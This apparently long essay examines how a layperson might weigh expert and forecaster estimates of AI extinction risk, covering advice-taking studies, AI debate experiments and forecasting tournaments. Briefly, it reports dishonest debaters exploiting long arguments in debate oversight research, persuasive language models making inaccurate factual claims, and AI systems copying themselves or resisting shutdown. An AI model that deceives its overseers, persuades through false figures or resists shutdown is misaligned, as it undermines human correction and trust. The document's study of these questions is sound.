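Many people avoid averaging because they misunderstand it. Mannes and his co-authors told 96 adults about five forecasters who predicted attendance at film screenings, with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They asked how large the error would be if somebody averaged the five forecasts. Sixty-seven of the 96 said 30, the average of the five errors, which would be right only if errors in opposite directions never cancelled.

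Having an opinion of your own also seems to make it harder to use advice well. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, gave people identical feedback about how accurate the estimates had been in the past. People combining two other people's estimates tended to average them, but people revising their own often ignored the advice. Someone with an impression of AI extinction risk could therefore write it down, pretend that a stranger of the same ability and experience wrote it, and then decide how much weight it deserves next to the experts' numbers.

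*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, defends the habit of discounting advice. People bring habits to the laboratory from a world where trusting too easily can be very harmful, because some advisers want to sell them something. This is a fair reason to be wary of a company's reassurances or a charity's fundraising letter, but it doesn't explain why people would discount advice from an honest friend who knows more than they do.

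### More advisers

People make poor use of additional advisers too. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) found that participants gave all their advisers together about the same weight whether there were two, four or eight. They also discounted opinions that were far from their own. Advice still made them substantially more accurate, but less than it could have. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% will find most safety researchers' estimates very distant, and will be tempted to ignore the people who would change their estimate most.

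Agreement can instead lead people to trust others' opinions too much. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) studied opinions that agreed only because of how they had been sampled. They argue that people put some trust in this kind of agreement and undervalue independent opinions that conflict, so people can be more confident in their less accurate judgements. A reader who follows ten like-minded writers on AI is collecting this kind of sample.

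### The whole crowd, the best judge or a small group

The student's choice between the largest group and the most capable one closely resembles one that Mannes and his colleagues studied. They compared three policies: averaging everyone's estimates, following the person with the best record, and averaging the estimates of a few people with the best records. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates, in which nearly 1,400 people had guessed things like temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. For each question, they divided a policy's error by the average individual's error, so lower percentages are better.

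| Policy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Follow the best judge on the last question | 88% | 85% |
| Follow the best judge on the record so far | 75% | 90% |
| Average a small group, chosen on the last question | 66% | 74% |
| Average a small group, chosen on the record so far | 58% | 76% |

The figures for small groups are averages across groups of two to ten people. Following the best judge was clearly the worst of the three policies. In the second half of 2005, for example, the economist Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50. In the next half-year he came 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. He may well be a good economist, but a good part of any winner's lead is luck, which doesn't carry over to the next forecasts.

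The difference between small groups and the whole crowd was much smaller. Small groups convincingly beat the crowd in only one of the four comparisons, where economists were chosen by their latest forecasts, and the gain was five percentage points. In the laboratory data, groups chosen by their performance on the last question needed five members to match the crowd and did not beat it at any size. Groups chosen on a longer record did better, but needed seven members to beat the crowd reliably.

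These figures come from an early draft. In the version published in 2014 as *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, the three researchers used 90 data sets and settled on averaging the top five. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a class in which Soll asks students to guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. One student is off by $45 on average, the average of two students by $35, and the average of three by $30.

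People who can choose which experts to average seem to favour small groups, but make them too small. Mannes and his colleagues asked 80 students to forecast interest rates over 24 periods by relying on any of 11 economists. Half of the students had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11, and they chose one economist 80% of the time. The other half could also average any subset, and mostly did, but they most often chose just two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. Always averaging the top two economists from the previous period would have been slightly worse than averaging all 11, while averaging the top three would have been slightly better.

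### How to choose the small group

All these small groups were chosen by their records on the same kind of question. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) tested how much the method of choosing matters, using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in America and the euro area. A small group of the forecasters with the smallest squared errors over all past periods did no better than the whole crowd, but a group chosen on the latest quarter alone had a squared error 16% lower than the crowd's. The best method, which cut the squared error by 26%, started with the whole crowd and repeatedly dropped the forecaster whose removal helped most. This method can keep someone with a mediocre record whose errors offset everyone else's.

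Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, turn the same idea into a measure of each person's contribution. They score the crowd's average forecast with and without each person. The difference, averaged over many questions, is that person's contribution. People who make the average forecast worse get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to how much they improve it.

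For example, suppose three people give probabilities of 60%, 60% and 90% to an event that then happens. On Budescu and Chen's scale, where 100 is perfect and a forecast of 50% scores 75, their average of 70% scores 91. Without the third person, the average would be 60% and would score 84, so her contribution is +7. Removing just one of the other two would raise the average to 75% and the score to about 94, so each of them contributes about −3. All three thought the event more likely than not, but only the third person's contribution is positive, because she knew something that the crowd did not.

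The measure therefore rewards people who are right when most others are wrong, much like the Slate Star Codex proposal to count only departures from the consensus. Budescu and Chen tested it on 1,233 volunteers' forecasts about current events and found that it beat both simple averaging and weighting people by their own past scores. It improved forecasts of inflation from the European Central Bank's panel of economists but, as Olsson and Loveday point out, not those of growth. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

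You can't calculate anyone's contribution to forecasts of extinction, and credentials may be a poor substitute. DellaVigna and Pope asked academics and non-experts to predict how various incentives would affect people's effort in an experiment. The academics were more accurate as a group, though not at ranking the incentives from best to worst. The more distinguished academics did no better than the others. Measures such as people's accuracy on some of the questions were more useful, and DellaVigna and Pope used them to find non-experts who went on to beat the academics.

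Five to seven people chosen at random are likely to outperform a larger crowd on yes-or-no questions, according to research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues described by the Santa Fe Institute. Suppose that each person has an 80% chance of being right on half the questions, which are easy, and a 40% chance on the other half, which are misleading. The majority of five people is right 63% of the time overall. The majority of 101 people is right on almost every easy question and wrong on almost every misleading one, so it is right only 51% of the time. If AI extinction is a misleading question, a large survey is more likely to give the wrong answer than a small one, and you can't tell from the survey which kind of question it is.

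The most useful lesson for the student is to avoid relying on one person when several of similar ability are available. Averaging the views of five careful people who disagree, some safety researchers and some critics, would probably work better than adopting the view of whichever one seems cleverest. The exception is when one person is far better than the rest and the student can recognise who it is, but the economists' results suggest that people think they have found such a person much more often than they have.

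### Judging a debate about a text you cannot see

People in all these experiments see numbers without reasons. Other researchers have tested whether someone who knows little can work out who is right by listening to people who know more. Much of this work comes from AI safety research, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. One proposal for supervising them is to have two systems argue in front of a human judge.

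The first results were discouraging. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people hard questions about a long passage, with too little time to read it all. Some people also saw short arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. The arguments made no difference to their accuracy, even when each side could reply to the other.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed longer exchanges and got a better result. Two people read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge couldn't see the story, but the debaters could show short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned one person who had read the story and was told to defend the wrong answer half the time. These conversations were longer, but judges chose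 the right answer 74% of the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the debaters with language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, presumably because a skilled debater can make a stronger case for a true answer than for a false one. The models are now several generations old, and current ones argue much better, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that non-experts could use a debate to judge more accurately.

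These experiments support the student who reads both sides, but they don't show that doing so beats deference. They compared debate with a single adviser who was wrong half the time by design. An honest person who had read the story would have been right far more than 84% of the time, so the judge would have done best to ask them. Debate helps if you can't tell which of the informed people to believe. The student is in that position with the expert groups, but perhaps not with the friend.

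Quotations also helped the judge a lot, because the judge could rely on them without trusting anyone's interpretation. Quotations could help in the same way with a few disputed points about AI, such as what a system did in a published test, but many disputed points are about systems that don't exist, so there is nothing to quote.

Judges in the story experiments also had no reason to care about the answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and had AI systems argue about whether particular claims were true. People's judgements were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream views considerably more than it helped the sceptics. This suggests that debate can help people who already have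 an opinion, but may help least when their opinion is furthest from the truth.

### Doing your own research

Most people who investigate AI risk search the internet rather than watch a structured debate. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether recent news articles were true, and professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles. Some participants had to search online for evidence before answering. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles. In the first, it raised the probability of rating a false article as true by 19%, so a 30% chance would become about 36%.

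The researchers recorded some participants' search results and found the effect mainly in those who got poor-quality results. When a false story is new, the pages about it are often other versions of it, because reliable outlets have not yet covered it or see no reason to. Someone who finds three such pages may think that three sources have confirmed the story.

This is some evidence against judging for yourself, but it concerns a quick search for a specific claim. The debate about AI extinction has gone on for years and has capable people on both sides, so a search will find real arguments. The greater danger is that your search terms determine which side you read. A person who searches for "AI doom debunked" and one who searches for "why AI will kill us" may each spend an evening on careful research and end up disagreeing more than before.

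### Persuasion without truth

The more persuasive debaters in Khan's experiment helped judges find the truth, but each of them had an opponent. Without an opponent, a more persuasive speaker can be less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The most persuasive models gave many facts and figures. Many of these were wrong, and few people check figures during a conversation.

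A later preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation shows only that the listener was persuaded, and a system with this skill could presumably argue persuasively for either side of most questions.

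Being convinced by one skilled advocate, human or machine, is therefore weak evidence for the student. It deserves more weight if the student is still convinced after the best available critic has had a chance to answer. Someone who asks an AI system about extinction risk could at least ask it to argue each side in a separate conversation, then check a few of the factual claims each side depends on.

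### How AI extinction differs from these tasks

Some features of these tasks carry over to AI extinction risk. A judge who can't see the story is in much the same position as Goldman's novice. People's habits of favouring their own estimates and looking for a single best expert probably don't depend on the subject.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that people should have listened more. Choosing the best small groups also required quick feedback, because members had to be ranked on earlier questions. Without such a ranking, a "select" group may just be five people chosen because somebody admires them, so on extinction it is safer to average the views of a wide range of people.

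The arguments in the experiments were also short. One quotation was usually enough to show that a debater had misread a story, but the case for extinction from AI has many steps, and so do most replies to it. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 67%, even though no single step looks doubtful. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters exploited this by building long arguments in which the honest side could see that something was wrong but couldn't say where. Judges had no way to tell such an argument from a sound one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have since proposed debate rules and proved that they deal with the problem under certain assumptions, but human judges may not behave as the proof requires.

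In the story experiments, the wrong side also knew that it was wrong, whereas AI safety researchers and their critics mostly believe what they say. Each side has also already heard the other's best arguments. Participants in a forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other about AI extinction risk and largely failed. A layperson who listens to the same arguments for an evening and comes away certain has probably missed whatever kept better-informed people on the other side from changing their minds.

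## Forecasting tournaments on AI and other catastrophic risks

The tournament whose participants argued for months about AI extinction grew out of research that the political scientist Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s. He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics professionally to estimate the probabilities of future events, some within their specialism and some outside it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did hardly better inside their specialism than outside it, and that crude rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than they were in both cases. Knowledge did help up to a point, since the experts easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. After that, thinking style mattered more than specialism. People who borrowed from many theories and often changed their minds did better than those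 who explained everything with one big theory.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting contest on world politics and economics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with a large team of online volunteers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how they picked out the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams where they could improve each other's forecasts. Their entry won easily, and people have often claimed that it beat intelligence analysts with access to secret reports.

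Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin challenged this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the group's probability. Tetlock and Mellers pooled their volunteers' forecasts with a carefully tuned formula. When the volunteers traded in a market too, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of their reported advantage may have come from the formula.

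Choosing forecasters by their record still improved accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for the other volunteers, where lower is better. It also cautions that tournament questions are much more clear-cut than most real problems. So by 2022 there was good evidence that selected generalists could do about as well as specialists on political questions a year or two ahead, but almost none about questions that take decades to resolve or about new technology.

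### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then combined each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to form merged groups, whose members debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

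The organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped other people to forecast better, and rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions that nobody can check in time. Each participant gives their own probability and predicts the other participants' answers, and is scored on that prediction. The idea is that if careful people tend to get closer to the truth, predicting their answers well requires working out the truth yourself. But the best score goes to whoever best predicts the group's answers even when the whole group makes the same mistake, and the researchers admit that the method has no objective answer to check against.

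The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
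| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 3% is the median of the 29 AI experts who answered, and the 0.38% is the median of 88 superforecasters. The institute's table does not contain the 3.9% that some websites give for the AI experts. The table's 3.99% is a forecast of an AI catastrophe from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The experts from all fields together put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

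The experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, so the two groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. They disagree less about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's 2100 median for extinction by its 2100 median for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters thought roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction, and experts roughly 25%.

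Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts is about what happens once AI can match people, rather than how soon it will. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, compared with nine times before.

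Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Since knowing a lot about machine learning is no reason to expect a nuclear war, this pattern suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influenced participants' estimates for every risk, including AI.

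### Why nobody moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading people. They argue that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

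The first observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Even without any bias, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The second is harder to explain away because it is a mistake about something the tournament could check. But it concerns only one side, and the superforecasters changed their views no more than the experts did.

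Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one person complained that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that a reply could take more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had changed their mind in many conversations but doubted they ever had in a written comment thread. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion across far too many questions. In an account quoted at length on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he said that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and that he found no way to make them look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

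### Doubts about the participants and their incentives

McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers had apparently chosen experts for their respectable publications about one of the risks, which does not require experience building AI systems. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He rejected the idea that they were simply poor forecasters, because both groups gave sensible answers to questions with plenty of past data, such as how much the planet would warm.

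The experts who finished may also have been unrepresentative. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to the idea that AI could kill everyone. Another quoted the institute's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement had worried about AI for years, so the 3% may partly reflect who the organisers recruited.

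A third commenter listed forecasters outside the tournament who had strong records, including Metaculus and a team called Samotsvety, and noted that they put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because his own estimate was high.

The incentives are easier to defend. Nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, so a selfish forecaster might as well give a low number. Alexander answers that most of the prize money was for other things, such as good arguments and predictions about nearer events. Surviving until 2100 would also do little for anyone's reputation, because survival is only 1.03 times as likely if the chance of AI extinction was 0.38% as it is if the chance was 3%. Both groups also faced the same incentives, so incentives can't easily explain why one group's estimate was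 eight times the other's.

How the organisers asked the question may have mattered more than the money. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for the odds, such as "1 in 1,000". Those asked for odds gave estimates about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the format would affect the tournament's participants much less, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but nobody had tested it, and an effect one ten-thousandth as large would still multiply an estimate by 100.

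Finally, the forecasts are old. Participants stopped revising them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts. On Metaculus, by contrast, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the same period.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck.

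In a sample of educated members of the public, the typical person did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, which is level with a participant at the 3rd percentile. This is the best reply to people who doubted the participants' forecasting skill, though it covers only short-range questions.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about how AI systems would perform on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

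| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. Suppose you started out thinking that the two groups were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. A single result that one group considered 2.5 times as likely as the other did should raise your probability for that group to about 72%. These four results all reflect the same surge in what AI systems could do, so together they count for little more than one, whereas four independent results would make you almost certain.

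On green technology, unlike AI, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology they studied than the generalists did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced rapidly, and less accurate about green technology, which did not. The two groups' near parity overall is therefore compatible with each being clearly better in some fields, and the AI questions alone do not show that specialists are generally the safer guide.

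The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a far bigger gain than anyone could get by picking the right group. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the first rule, but not the second. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Tetlock found something similar about political experts, but the result doesn't help with extinction, because a rule that predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero every year and be right until the year it happened.

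### Why accuracy did not reveal whom to believe about extinction

The more accurate participants did not lean one way on long-range risk, although the institute had hoped they would. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. For example, superforecasters and experts differed little or not at all on three questions about AI test scores in 2030. People who make the same short-range forecasts get the same accuracy score, whatever they think will happen by 2100.

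The accuracy scores also combined AI questions with ones on climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasters who expected technology to move fast did better on the AI questions but worse on the climate technology ones, so their overall scores are weak evidence of how well they judge AI.

Luck is another reason. With 38 questions, many of them related, much of the difference between participants' scores is due to chance, which hides any link between skill and their other views. Suppose that true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with long-range estimates, and that luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores (both figures are invented). The expected correlation between scores and estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and a tournament with 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. So nobody can yet use these scores to say which side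 is more credible, though skill may still be relevant to judging extinction risk.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, this time only on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. A participant in the first tournament commented on Astral Codex Ten that much more effort went into understanding disagreements this time.

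The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussion didn't cause all of the worried group's drop, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public.

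The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. The institute therefore asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100.

A question is a good crux if its answer is uncertain and would change your estimate a lot. The institute gives the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25%. One question has a 20% chance of lowering her estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 25%, as they must, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. A comparable question for a sceptic at 1% has a 20% chance of raising his estimate to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%. These are good questions by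 the study's standards, but even if he got the more alarming answer and she got the more reassuring one, his estimate of 3.37% would still be below hers of 6.2%.

One of the best questions for both groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being switched off. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between the middle pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

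The institute's account includes no results for these questions, most of which resolve in 2030. Any question about whether something will happen by then could resolve early as yes, but it can resolve as no only at the deadline. Even if all the questions were answered, most of the gap would remain, unless people turn out to be worse at predicting their own changes of mind than assumed in the study.

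Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

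The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. In principle, someone could test both attitudes by checking how often long theoretical arguments about technology have proved correct. Until somebody does, choosing between the groups on these grounds means relying on your own impression of how the world works.

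### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters who answer questions about AI every few months, which should eventually measure their accuracy much better than one tournament can. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This early evidence on accuracy agrees with the tournament's.

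The superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how large AI's impact will be. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from June 2026, compares the answers of 264 panel members who rated that impact in both the first and eighth rounds, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between them by about half. Good forecasters should change their minds when they have been wrong, and the 2022 superforecasters had been more wrong about AI than the experts. But the impact hasn't happened yet, so we can't tell from these figures how accurate either group is. The question also didn't cover extinction, on which the groups could still disagree as much as before.

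### If you have no record of your own

Someone who has never scored their forecasts should assume that they are about as good as the educated public's, which in 2025 meant less accurate than about 97% of the tournament's participants. Part of that gap presumably reflects effort, since participants spent dozens of hours on their forecasts and discussed them with other people. The student could close some of the gap by working as hard, but couldn't tell from working on the question of extinction whether the effort had made their forecasts more accurate.

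On short-range questions about AI, such a person should start from the median of a good group and then expect somewhat faster progress than it predicts. This adjustment is a rare case where an outsider can improve on the experts, because the tournament measured a bias toward underestimating progress and the panel's results suggest that it has persisted. To test whether you can do better than this, you can write down your forecasts for a year, before looking at anyone else's, and compare your score with the median's. A good result would justify trusting your own judgment more about next year's AI systems, but not about extinction.

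Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He admitted that the tournament removed all his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts, but after thinking it over he lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%. In log-odds, that is about a fifth of the way to the experts' 3% and a tenth of the way to the superforecasters' 0.38%. People in laboratory studies typically move further than that, going 30% of the way towards a single stranger's estimate.

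He changed his estimate so little mainly because McCluskey's account made the superforecasters' arguments sound like the poor ones he had heard many times before. He had a point about AI progress, since the people who suspected hype in 2022 turned out to have made worse forecasts on the four AI tests. But a flaw in the superforecasters' reasoning is a reason to prefer the experts. They made better forecasts on those tests and knew the arguments for worrying, and their estimate was still less than a tenth of his.

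## Surveys of expert groups on AI extinction, and what combining them gives

Scott Alexander weighed his estimate against those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Other groups have given estimates too, including a much larger sample of the people who build and study AI systems.

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

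The main question was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that researchers in the field can't agree on anything, so there is no consensus for a non-expert to trust.

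*Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 round, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10% in about a year, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

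Older surveys are harder to compare because they used a different question. In 2016, researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5% in that survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) and 2% in a similar survey from 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

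Safety researchers give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The table lists these figures alongside the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's two studies.

| Group | Year asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
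| AI safety leaders at a summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried participants in the smaller study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the smaller study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

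Academic critics have no row of their own, partly because many of them refuse to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are guesswork. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same attitude when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. Taking the median of the numbers leaves out that third group, although its members have a definite view.

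### Whether the worried researchers know more

Many machine-learning researchers may not have looked into AI extinction risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would resist being switched off. The experts fell roughly into two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises as people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

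Field's result fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that most researchers with low estimates have not found a flaw in this argument. But some of the other 79% may know the argument without knowing its name. Familiarity could also be a result of concern rather than a cause, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study is evidence that ignorance doesn't explain most of the gap. The sceptics in it came to understand the worried group's arguments well but hardly changed their estimates. Most of these sceptics were superforecasters, though, and machine-learning researchers might respond differently.

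### People who state a number in public

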